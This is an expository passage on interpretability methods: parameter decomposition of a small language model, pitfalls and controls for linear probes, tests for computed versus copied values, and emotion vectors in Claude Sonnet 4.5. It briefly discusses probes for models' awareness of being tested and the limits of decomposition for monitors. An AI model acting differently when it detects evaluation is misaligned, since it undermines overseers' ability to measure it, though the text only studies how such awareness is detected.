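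$$\Delta h = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top } k} w_e(h)\,\mathrm{MLP}_e(h),$$

where the factors $w_e$ come from the scores. The list of chosen experts at every layer and token is the routing record. It can rule an expert out with certainty: if the router did not pick expert 5 of layer 12 at token 200, that expert added nothing to the stream there. (It may have run at token 10, and attention can carry the results forward.)

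The record is much less informative about what the chosen experts did. If a layer has 8 experts and the router picks 2, there are 28 possible pairs, so the record holds less than 5 bits per layer. Each expert is a whole MLP with perhaps thousands of neurons, and a single expert might handle French verbs, chess notation and closing brackets. Several experts may also have learned the same computation, so two tokens with different records could be processed the same way. Developers commonly train routers to spread tokens evenly, so some choices may depend more on balancing load than on the text. Most of these models have no experts in their attention blocks, so the record doesn't cover attention.

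To identify a computation, an investigator needs units that are much smaller than experts and that can also be found in dense models. Parameter decomposition is one method for finding such units. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, compares the method to a very fine-grained mixture of experts.

### Splitting a matrix into pieces

Parameter decomposition rewrites each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of the simplest possible matrices:

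$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top .$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix of the form $a b^\top$ introduced earlier, which reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. Researchers call these terms "subcomponents", but we will call them "pieces".

There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix in this way. For example, two pieces are enough to rebuild a matrix that maps five input numbers to two output numbers, but almost every input needs both. The same matrix can also be split into five pieces, one for each input number, and an input with a single non-zero entry then needs only one of them. Splitting a matrix into more pieces can therefore reduce the number needed at a time, and the method looks for splits that do this.

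The idea is that a token shouldn't depend on weights that are irrelevant to it. In an example from Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, if a prompt doesn't call for the capital of France, removing the weights that encode that fact shouldn't make the predictions worse.

To find such pieces, researchers train them together with a second network, the causal importance function. At each token, this network uses the studied model's activations to compute a value $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every piece. Removing a piece with a value of 1 would change the output, while a piece with a value of 0 could be wholly or partly removed without changing it. Researchers predict these values because measuring them would take far too many forward passes. Even with 40 pieces, there are about a trillion combinations of removals.

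The next step checks the predictions. Training draws a mask for each piece from the range between its importance and 1,

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1,$$

and runs the model with the masked matrix

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top .$$

If $g_c$ is 1, the piece stays fully on. If $g_c$ is 0.4, the mask can take any value from 0.4 to 1, and if $g_c$ is 0, it can take any value from 0 to 1. The output should stay the same whatever values the masks take.

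The training loss is a weighted sum of terms, each of which enforces one requirement.

- Faithfulness to the weights: the pieces should add up to the original matrix, so the loss penalises $\|W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top\|^2$. The 2026 version puts any remainder into an extra piece that always has an importance of zero.
- Faithfulness to the computation: the masked model should make the same predictions as the original, so the loss penalises the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ between them.
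- Minimality: few pieces should be important at any token, so the loss penalises $\sum_c |g_c|^p$ for some $p > 0$. Without this term, the importance function could score perfectly by giving every piece a 1.
- Simplicity: each piece should do one job. Making every piece rank-one goes some way towards this, and the 2026 version adds a penalty on how often a piece is needed.

The frequency penalty multiplies each $|g_c|^p$ by $\log_2(1 + n_c)$, where $n_c$ is the sum of that piece's $|g_c|^p$ over the batch. Suppose a piece does two unrelated jobs, each needed on 100 tokens. Up to a constant factor, its penalty is $200 \times \log_2 201 \approx 1{,}530$, while two separate pieces would have a total penalty of $2 \times 100 \times \log_2 101 \approx 1{,}332$. The minimality term alone is 200 in both cases, so it doesn't favor separating the jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem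 in some decompositions, where a piece did one thing when its reading was strongly positive and something unrelated when it was strongly negative.

The method took about sixteen months to reach this form. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the attribution-based version in January 2025. It scored components by their gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a component changes slightly. According to a summary by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, training then kept only the highest-scoring components and required them to reproduce the output. Each component was as large as the whole network, and the researchers had to guess in advance how many a typical input would need. Gradients can also be misleading. When an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes hardly affect it, so a component can have a tiny gradient even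 if removing it would change the output a lot.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the whole-network components with rank-one pieces and the gradients with random masks. The method recovered the known mechanisms of the toy networks it was tested on, including two that were too difficult for the earlier version. The adversarial version of May 2026 keeps the random masks and also searches for the most damaging masks that the importance values allow. It was the first version to decompose a complete language model.

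### Testing every combination of removals

Removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once and checking that the output stays the same is not enough to show that they are unimportant, and neither is removing them one at a time. Suppose the rest of the network contributes 10 to some output. If piece A adds 3 and piece B adds −3, removing both leaves the output at 10, even though removing either one alone would change it. If A and B instead each supply 3, but the next step caps their total at 3, removing either one alone changes nothing, while removing both lowers the output from 13 to 10.

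| Pieces left in | A and B cancel | A and B are redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 13 |
| A only | 13 | 13 |
| B only | 7 | 13 |
| Neither | 10 | 10 |

When the pieces cancel, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the result by 3. A test that removed them only together would class both as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the output to stay the same whichever combination of unimportant pieces is removed, so both pieces here count as important. If the importance function wrongly assigned both pieces zero, random masks would produce an error of $3(m_A - m_B)$, with an average size of 1. An adversarial search would turn one piece fully on and the other fully off, and find the error of 3.

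When two pieces are redundant, removing one at a time makes both look dispensable, even though the network needs one of them. Testing combinations catches this, because importances of 0 for both would allow a mask that removes both. But it doesn't determine which piece is important. Giving A an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0 satisfies the requirement, and so does the reverse. Values of 0.5 for both also work, since the masks then always leave a total of at least 3. The minimality penalty for that solution is $2 \times 0.5^p$, which is lower than the other solutions' penalty of 1 if $p$ is greater than 1 and higher if $p$ is less than 1. So an importance of 0 doesn't prove that a piece did nothing, and an importance of 0.5 may partly reflect the choice of exponent. Backup components make importances even harder to interpret, because they change their behaviour after a removal.

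The requirement also covers partial removals. According to a reply in the discussion of *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, a component counts as inactive only if the output stays the same at every stage from fully on to fully off.

This strictness also rules out a copy that is just a lookup table. Such a copy would have a separate component for each training input, which gives exactly the right output and is marked as important only on that input. With only that component switched on, the copy would match the original perfectly, but we would learn nothing about how the network works. Random or adversarial masks would leave hundreds of the other components partly on at the same time, which would ruin the output.

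Bushnaq and colleagues studied a model that, given "The princess lost", assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". They looked for the smallest set of pieces of the model's weights that could produce this prediction with everything else removed, and found six. These form two interpretable pathways. One carries forward the female gender of "princess", and the other responds to "lost" by favouring an object pronoun. With only these six pieces on, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, but when an adversary could choose which of the other pieces to switch back on, it fell below 0.0005.

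Repeating the search with adversarial masks gave 150 pieces. The extra 144 probably include many that hold down competing predictions, which don't arise when the six pieces run alone. Even the larger set is incomplete, since an adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. The pieces sufficient for an answer can therefore be a small fraction of those the model relies on. The researchers think this affects much of the earlier work on finding subnetworks by masking.

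### A language model in 9,972 pieces

The model in that experiment has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on ordinary text and decomposed its 24 non-embedding weight matrices. The decomposition started with 38,912 pieces, and 9,972 ended up "alive", meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. At an average position the model needed 205 of the live pieces, or 2.1%.

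| Layer | Alive pieces | Needed per position | Share of alive pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

The last layer accounts for 45% of the pieces needed at a typical position, and layer 1 for 9%. Layer 0 has the most pieces but needs the smallest share of them at a time, perhaps because many of them respond to particular words.

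The 2.1% is a share of pieces, not of weights. A rank-one piece generally has a non-zero value in every entry of its matrix, so 205 pieces can involve nearly all the individual weights. The percentage also depends on the denominator, and would be 0.5% if measured against all 38,912 pieces provided.

The number of alive pieces seems to depend more on the model than on the settings. In four further runs, the team provided between half and four times as many pieces as before, and each run used 6,500 to 7,000 of them, by a slightly different definition of "alive". The team also trained transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that imitate an MLP with a wide layer of sparse units. The number of units the transcoders used grew roughly in line with the number available. The stable count of alive pieces is also an advantage over SAE units, whose firing frequencies depend heavily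 on the size of the dictionary.

Another way to check a piece's label is to change the piece and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. One piece in layer 2 is needed mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". When the researchers rewrote its output direction to favour the letter "o", the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers say they picked an easy case, so the edit supports the label on that piece but gives little evidence about the other 9,971.

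### How much the needed pieces leave out

A model that runs only the 205 pieces predicts worse than the original, so those pieces are not all that matters. When only pieces with non-zero importance stay on, the loss, which is the average negative log probability of the correct next token, rises from 2.71 to 2.94. The geometric average of the probability of the correct token therefore falls by about a fifth. The original model had a loss of 2.94 after using 11.8% of its training compute.

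| Pieces left on | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Needed pieces fully on, others partly on at random | 2.84 |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The pieces with zero importance must have some collective effect, because leaving them partly on at random gives better predictions than removing them. The line between needed and unneeded pieces is also partly a matter of choice. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a better method would rank pieces by the size of their effect, so that an investigator could choose between a shorter description and a more accurate one.

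The gap is larger in the adversarial test, where an adversary may alter only the supposedly unneeded pieces and optimises the masks to do the most damage. The divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would diverge by at most $\ln 50{,}277 \approx 10.8$. After 160 steps, the damaged model is therefore far worse than one that guesses at random, so some combinations of the "unneeded" pieces clearly matter.

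How worrying this is depends on how much robustness to require, and the team has no firm answer. Requiring total robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can add up many tiny, accidental overlaps between unused pieces until they disturb the output. Requiring too little would undermine a main purpose of the method, combining explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model. The team suggests requiring robustness against the removals that an investigator would realistically make. This is sensible for editing a model, but less reassuring for a monitor that has to guarantee that some set of weights played no part in an answer.

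### Interacting with the input and being needed

Bushnaq and colleagues use two definitions of an active piece. By one of them, a piece is active to the extent that it interacts with the activations, measured by

$$a_c = \|u_c\|\,(v_c \cdot h),$$

where $h$ is the vector entering the matrix. By the other, a piece is active when its causal importance is high, that is, when the output needs it. A piece with $a_c = 0$ writes nothing, so every needed piece must also interact. Many pieces interact without being needed.

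One cause is superposition, in which a network represents more quantities than its vectors have dimensions. The quantities' directions can't all be at right angles, so a vector that represents one quantity also has a small component along others. Two random directions in this model's 768 dimensions have a typical dot product of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.04$. If 20 quantities are present with a strength of 1, a piece that measures an absent quantity will typically read about 0.16 instead of 0. Later steps can filter out such small values, in which case removing the piece changes almost nothing. Nearly every piece therefore interacts a little with nearly every token, although the output needs only about 205 pieces.

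A strong interaction may also have no effect. One query piece in layer 1 interacts strongly with most forms of "to be" and similar verbs such as "seems", but it is usually needed only after words like "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem". The query has an effect only when a key matches it, and the two key pieces that match it respond to "it" and "there". In "she is", the query piece still writes its signal, but no key matches it. The matching is imprecise, and "is" sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

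Counting SAE firings is closer to the first definition, since it records what is in the activations whether or not anything uses it. Causal importance is closer to the requirement that a quantity affect the output, though it applies to pieces of the weights, and a piece need not correspond to any quantity a person would name. It also includes effects on later tokens, because training compares predictions at every position in the passage and attention carries information forward. If a piece writes Anna's anger into a value vector at token 10 and a prediction at token 250 depends on it, the piece can count as needed at token 10, even if the next word would have been the same without it.

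### Pieces that nearly every token needs

Most pieces in layer 1 are needed on only a fraction of tokens, but two are needed on almost all of them: a query piece on 96.7% and a key piece on 99.8%. Together they direct attention to the tokens just before the current one. Removing that query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece in the layer had very little effect. The mechanism is spread over several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would have revealed only parts of it.

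The same query piece also pairs with another key piece, needed on 16% of tokens, that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to the last boundary in the text, which probably helps the model close brackets and continue lists. A computation can therefore be conditional even when one of its two pieces is always active, and an investigator who looked only at the query piece would miss the condition.

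A piece can also be needed everywhere without being informative. When the researchers traced how the model closes an angle bracket, they found an output piece in layer 3 whose removal destroyed the prediction. They think this piece mainly sets the typical size of the activations, like the near-constant values behind attention sinks.

The pieces that every token needs are also the hardest for the method to separate. It tells mechanisms apart by finding inputs that need one and not the other, and no such inputs exist for two mechanisms that every token needs. For example, the matrix that leaves a two-dimensional vector unchanged is the sum of a piece that copies the horizontal part and a piece that copies the vertical part, but it is also the sum of two pieces along the diagonals. If every input needs both pieces, the two splits are equally faithful and equally minimal. In the online discussion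 of the work by Bushnaq and colleagues, one commenter concedes that the method would have trouble with many circuits in one layer that every position of every prompt uses, but expects the problem to ease as soon as the circuits are idle on some tokens. The piece needed on 96.7% of tokens could therefore be one mechanism or a blend of several.

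## Reading a quantity with a probe

Firing counts and parameter decomposition produce units that the investigator then has to interpret. With a probe, the investigator starts by naming a quantity, such as whether Anna is angry. A good score doesn't show that the model computed the quantity, since a probe can score well for at least three other reasons.

### Training a probe

The investigator needs labelled texts, perhaps a thousand stories with Anna angry in half of them, and has to choose a layer and a token position from which to take the vector $h$. The position affects the probe's accuracy. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), probes recovered letter counts from the model Qwen2.5-3B with over 90% accuracy at individual tokens in the early layers and over 80% at the last token of the word. At the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, accuracy stayed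 below 80%.

For a yes-or-no quantity, the usual probe is logistic regression, which turns a reading along a direction $w$ into a probability:

$$\hat p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise a loss such as the one in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026),

$$\sum_i \beta_{y_i}\big[-y_i \log \hat p_i - (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\big] + \lambda \|w\|^2,$$

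where $y_i$ is 1 or 0, $\beta$ gives the rarer label more weight and $\lambda$ keeps $w$ small. If $h$ has 8,192 entries and there are only a thousand examples, some $w$ will almost always fit any labels at all, even random ones. Only the score on examples kept out of training counts.

Near-duplicate examples must all go in the training set or all in the test set. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer questions about scientists correctly. The score was AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). One probe on a Llama model scored 0.904 when the questions were split at random, which let it learn facts about particular people, but only 0.765 when all questions about a person were kept on the same side of the split.

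Leakage can also lower a probe's score. The dataset in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) has two versions of each example with opposite labels, so a random split often puts a near-copy of a test item in the training set with the opposite label. Accuracy at one layer was 24%, below chance, and rose to 56% when both versions were kept on the same side of the split. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) avoids both problems by keeping paired sentences together and never using the same sentence context for training and testing.

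A last check is to test the probe on a kind of data that was not in its training set. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe trained on four types of reasoning error also flagged a fifth, so it is unlikely to have learned only the surface signs of each type.

### When the input already carries the answer

A model computes its activations from the text, so a probe may do well simply because the words reveal the answer. Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the text can test for this. In 2025, Abdelnabi and Salem trained a probe to detect when Qwen3-32B shows awareness of being tested. The probe was 95.1% accurate. *PRISM* (2026) ran a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, on the same sentences. It reached 96.5%, relying most on "test", "hypothetical" and "testing", so the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it detected anything beyond those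 words.

Other probes are more accurate than classifiers that use only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to identify which capabilities a request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the text-only classifiers.

An untrained network is another useful baseline. It has the same design as the model but random weights, so it mixes information from neighbouring words but has learned nothing about language. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech. A linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained network given the same word vectors. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer seems to have learned almost nothing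 about parts of speech.

### When the probe does the computing

The near-tie has another possible explanation. A probe can learn which word it is looking at and memorise that word's usual part of speech, in which case the probe has done the work. Hewitt and Liang measured this with a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of the 45 in use, so that "table" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. They define

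$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the large MLP also learned nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random tags. Shrinking the MLP made it more selective, but dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, didn't reliably do so.

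Selectivity also separates ELMo from the untrained network. The linear probe was almost equally accurate on both, but its selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. The probe seems to have relied more on memorisation with the untrained network, where individual words were easier to identify.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this measure because the control task is unlike language. A real tagger must decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb in each sentence, whereas the best solution to the control task is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary tags takes many bits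 to describe, so this measure penalises it without needing a separate control task.

A control task also has to preserve any shortcut in the data that a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) took internal states from a model's written reasoning and trained probes to predict which ones would let the model answer directly when inserted into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position. The real probes detected more than position, beating the controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

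### When the probe reads a correlated cue

A selective probe can still read the wrong quantity. If Anna shouts in every training story where she is angry and in none where she is calm, a probe trained to detect her anger may detect shouting instead. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that the wording of the prompts alone predicted the labels in a test of evaluation awareness with an AUROC of 0.993, so any direction related to prompt format would separate the classes. Directions for evaluation awareness and refusal outperformed directions built from shuffled labels by more than two standard deviations in only 3 of the study's 11 combinations of model and concept.

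If the investigator can name the cue, conditional probing can remove it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline $B$ that contains the cue, and another on $B$ together with the activations:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0]).$$

The zeros only keep the two inputs the same length. Subtracting the baseline's score from the score on the activations can give the wrong answer, as an example in Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* shows. The example is a four-word sentence in which "record" has its less common part of speech. A baseline given each word without its context gets the other three right, scoring 75%. If the activations encode a part of speech only when it is unusual for the word, a probe on the activations alone scores 25%, and subtraction gives −50 points. A probe on the activations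 and the baseline together scores 100%, a gain of 25 points over the baseline.

In RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019, ordinary baseline subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing corrected this by showing that only the information already available from the word itself fades, while the information derived from context remains.

Hewitt and colleagues also make precise what a probe measures. Since the model computes $h$ from the text, $h$ can never hold more information about a label than the text does. An encrypted document likewise holds as much information about its topic as the original, but it is much less useful to a reader without the key. They therefore fix a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed probes and define the uncertainty that remains after reading $h$ as

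$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[h](Y)\big].$$

When $\mathcal V$ contains only linear probes, a lower value for $h$ than for the input means that the model has made the quantity easier to read. For Anna's anger, $B$ could count words such as "furious". The gain would then measure what the activations add to that count, which may include whose anger it is. Conditional probing can't remove the effect of a cue that the investigator hasn't thought of.

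### Copied, mixed or computed

These problems are worse in arithmetic, because an intermediate value is a function of numbers in the text. If a probe reads $a+b$ from the activations, the model may have added the two numbers, or the probe may have computed the sum from information about $a$ and $b$ in the activations.

Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, first measured how far such traces spread. He took 137 numbers from 77 mathematics questions and wrote ten versions of each question that differed only in that number's last digit. He then recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. For version $d$ of family $f$, he subtracted the family's average,

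$$\tilde h_{f,d} = h_{f,d} - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{d'=0}^{9} h_{f,d'},$$

which removes everything the ten versions share. A probe trained on $\tilde h$ and tested on new kinds of question recovered the digit well in four models, two standard ones (Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B) and two looped ones (Ouro-1.4B and 2.6B), which run the same layers several times per token.

| Accuracy on the copied digit (chance 0.10) | Probe on minimal pairs | Probe on single prompts |
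|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.72–0.92 | 0.14–0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.75–0.98 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58–0.99 | 0.13–0.27 |

In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe could also read a number or a colour word from an added sentence unrelated to the problem. The last token therefore carries information about words that the answer doesn't need, and a probe for a computed value could be combining such information rather than reading the value itself.

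His test for a computed value begins by ruling out copies. If the activations hold separate copies of $a$ and $b$, any linear score has the form $s(a,b) = F(a) + G(b)$, and so

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0).$$

No threshold can then separate the two cases with an even sum from the two with an odd sum. A probe can still score above chance using only copies of the digits, because a threshold can classify three of the four cases correctly. Shalev Merin therefore trains the same probe on plain codes for the digits and counts only what the activations add to that score, which is conditional probing with the inputs as the baseline.

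A positive result shows that the network has combined the numbers somehow. But a generic nonlinear mixture makes $a+b$ and $a-b$ readable alike, whichever the problem calls for. So the next step changes the operation and keeps the numbers: in one version a friend gave Maya $b$ stickers, in the other the friend took $b$. After removing the copies statistically, Shalev Merin measures how much of the remaining variance each candidate explains. Let $D_+$ be the share for $a+b$ minus the share for $a-b$ in the "gave" problems, and $D_-$ the reverse in the "took" problems. Their average,

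$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_+ + D_-),$$

cancels any fixed preference for sums or differences. He requires both terms to be positive and $I$ to be at least 30% of the share that the needed value explains on average. In 420 simulated networks that mixed their inputs without computing the value, the ratio never exceeded 19%.

Ouro-1.4B passed this test at one position, just before the last digit of the answer, in problems where the model subtracts a third number, $c$, without ever writing $a+b$. In the "gave" problems, the sum explained 0.6% of the remaining variance and the difference explained 0.4%. In the "took" problems, the sum explained 0.1% and the difference 0.8%. This puts the ratio at about 63%, but the signal is tiny, and it is ambiguous because adding $c$ back to the answer also gives $a+b$.

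The same test weakened another apparent finding, that Qwen2.5-7B works out a sub-answer before it starts to answer. A standard probe can read the sub-answer at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers directly, with an accuracy of up to 0.58, compared with 0.20 for always guessing the most common value. This seemed to contradict Kudo and colleagues' 2026 conclusion that models work out sub-answers only while writing out their reasoning. Shalev Merin found that the activations there combine the numbers rather than only copying them, but with a bias towards the difference whether the problem called for a sum or a difference. This mixing could explain the 0.58, so the probe's accuracy isn't good evidence of an early sub-answer.

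An earlier version of this new test compared accuracies and missed a value that the model was about to write, because a probe could read even random functions of the two numbers almost perfectly there. The current version passed two new checks of that kind. In small transformers trained from scratch, it also gave positive results at positions where nothing used the value. A positive result is therefore evidence that a value is present, but showing that the model uses it requires a causal test.

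### Following a login session

A 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B combined several of these controls. It used about 4,000 artificial sessions with a login system. A user can always read but can write only after logging in, three failed attempts lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the count. Each session is always in one of six states: logged in, locked, logged out with zero, one or two failures, or in breach of the rules. The transcript never names the state. After each event, a logistic probe predicted the state from the model's activations. The probe was trained and tested on different sessions.

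| Method | All positions | Positions where only the order of events decides |
|---|---|---|
| Most common state | 20% | |
| Classifier on the text alone | 76.9% | 53% |
| Best possible method that ignores order | | 60.4% |
| Probe | 88.6% | 80.8% |

The probe's overall accuracy of 88.6% is less impressive than it looks, since predicting from the text alone gives 76.9%. The right-hand column is better evidence. A login followed by a logout ends in a different state from a logout followed by a login. A method that ignores order does best by picking the most common final state for each collection of events, which is right 60.4% of the time. The probe was right 80.8% of the time, so the activations must carry information about order.

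Two further controls support this. The same probe did much worse on an untrained network. The experimenters also trained probes on meaningless labels tied to the phrasing of the transcripts, and found that high scores in the early layers came partly from memorised templates. So they used layer 18 for the later tests, even though layer 4 gave the highest accuracy.

Information about order does not amount to a tracked state. Whether a user is logged in depends mostly on the latest successful login or logout, so information copied from that one event could explain much of the 20-point margin. Telling two failures from three requires counting. On positions where order mattered, the probe chose correctly between "two failures" and "locked" only 50.8% of the time, and no layer did meaningfully better than chance. Stating the rules in the prompt raised accuracy only to 56%.

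The probe correctly identified "two failures" in 82% of cases right after a failed attempt, but in only 10% after five to eight uneventful turns, when it mostly predicted "locked". The experimenters interpreted this as the model becoming more confident of a lockout over time. But the probe could equally have learned a base rate. A locked account stays locked, so long uneventful stretches may be more common in locked sessions. A probe that could detect these stretches but not the number of failures would make the same errors.

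To test whether the model encoded a wrong count or no count at all, the experimenters trained two new probes on separate halves of the data and compared them on the positions that the original probe got wrong. The new probes agreed on only 34% of those positions. If the activations had clearly encoded a wrong count, both probes should have decoded it. The disagreement suggests that the probes' outputs were guesses, even though the original probe's confidence in its errors was 79% to 93%.

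### What a failed probe shows

Shalev Merin's results, partly from the same model, show why the experimenters went too far in concluding that the model doesn't store the count. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a digit that was demonstrably present was barely readable from single prompts. A weak trace of the failure count could likewise lead two probes to different predictions. Comparing sessions that are identical except for one failed attempt would be a fairer test.

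More training data may not make a probe accurate. With 45,249 training questions, the best single-prompt probe on Qwen2.5-7B recovered the copied digit 52% of the time, compared with 86% using minimal pairs. Accuracy also depends on token position. In Ouro-1.4B, a standard probe read a digit perfectly at the digit's own token but performed at chance from three tokens later onward.

The quantity may also have a form that a linear probe can't read. When Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo for which word each word in a sentence depends on, the best MLP they had tuned for selectivity scored 92.8%, and a simpler bilinear probe scored 91.0%. They took the gap as a sign that some information about syntax isn't linearly available, although the MLP's low selectivity makes this uncertain. A probe can also fail because of a bug. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* describes a probe on a Mistral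 model that scored at chance while the software was inserting the beginning-of-text marker twice.

Language models may still be able to represent counts despite the login result. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested seven models on counting words in lists. Probes recovered the true count with 92% to 98% accuracy, and with 85% to 96% accuracy even when the model's own answer was wrong. The probes didn't extend to counts outside their training range, so they might have failed on longer lists even if the models represented the count.

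Barez and colleagues therefore count it as a misuse of probing to conclude from low probe accuracy that a property is absent. Hewitt describes any extraction method as giving a lower bound on what a network encodes. A failed probe shows only that a given family of probes, trained on a given number of examples, could not recover the quantity at the layers and positions tested. The failure is stronger evidence of absence if the same set-up recovers a comparable quantity known to be present, if accuracy has stopped rising with more data, and if comparing minimal pairs also fails to reveal the quantity. Even then, failing to find Anna's anger at token 200 is what one would expect if the model had stored it at token 10.

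## Telling a persistent state from one recalled when needed

If a probe detects Anna's anger at token 10 but doesn't detect it at token 200, there are two likely explanations. The model may store the anger only in the keys and values of earlier tokens and retrieve it when the text returns to her. Or it may still represent the anger at token 200, but in a form the probe can't read. Telling these apart requires readings at many positions, including some where the anger is irrelevant to the text.

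### The persistence test

The investigator fits a direction $u$ on passages that express the state, because the labels are most reliable there. The next step is to write pairs of stories that differ only in their opening, with Anna angry in one and calm in the other, and to compute the average gap between the readings at every later position:

$$D_t = \mathbb{E}[u \cdot h_t \mid \text{angry}] - \mathbb{E}[u \cdot h_t \mid \text{calm}] .$$

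The texts are identical after the opening, so any nonzero $D_t$ there comes from the opening. If the state persists, $D_t$ stays clearly nonzero throughout the description of the kitchen. If the model recalls the state when needed, $D_t$ falls to about zero during that description and rises again at "Anna" or "she".

The investigator then takes readings on a large sample of natural text unrelated to the stories. The passages with the highest readings should be about anger. If they aren't, the direction probably responds to some quirk of the training stories, and a quirk present throughout a story looks just like a persistent state.

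A transformer rebuilds even a steady state at every position, so "persistent" here means only that the state can be read at each position. The test doesn't show how the state got there. It also covers only one direction at one layer, so a state can seem to lapse when the model has moved it to another direction.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, ran a version of this test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. Its instructions banned the emotion's name and direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey it through actions, dialogue and thoughts. For each emotion $e$, the researchers averaged the residual stream over all positions from the 50th token onwards, which gives $\bar h_e$, and subtracted the average over all emotions:

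$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'} .$$

They then removed from each vector the directions that account for half the variance in a set of neutral dialogues, to reduce readings unrelated to emotion. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

In large collections of documents and chats, each vector's readings were highest on passages that showed the matching emotion. The vectors also responded to meaning. When a user reported feeling great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the "terrified" reading in the late layers was higher than when the dose was 1,000 mg, though the two messages differed by only one digit.

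The readings were local. The vectors were most active on the parts of a story that expressed or implied the emotion, even though the averaging had given every position equal weight. In conversations, they tracked the emotion of whoever was speaking. The reading at the colon just before the assistant's reply correlated at 0.87 with the reading over the reply, compared with 0.59 for the reading at the end of the user's message. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors represent the "operative" emotion, the one relevant to the current text and the words that follow.

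One of their experiments closely matches the paired stories described above. A user says that things in their marriage have been "really hard" lately in one version and "really good" in the other, then describes an anniversary party in the same words. In the early layers, the difference in the "happy" reading between the two versions was largest at the word that differed and minimal in the shared text. In the late layers, it peaked at "throwing", near the start of the shared text, continued at a low level through the description of the party, and was large again at the colon before the reply.

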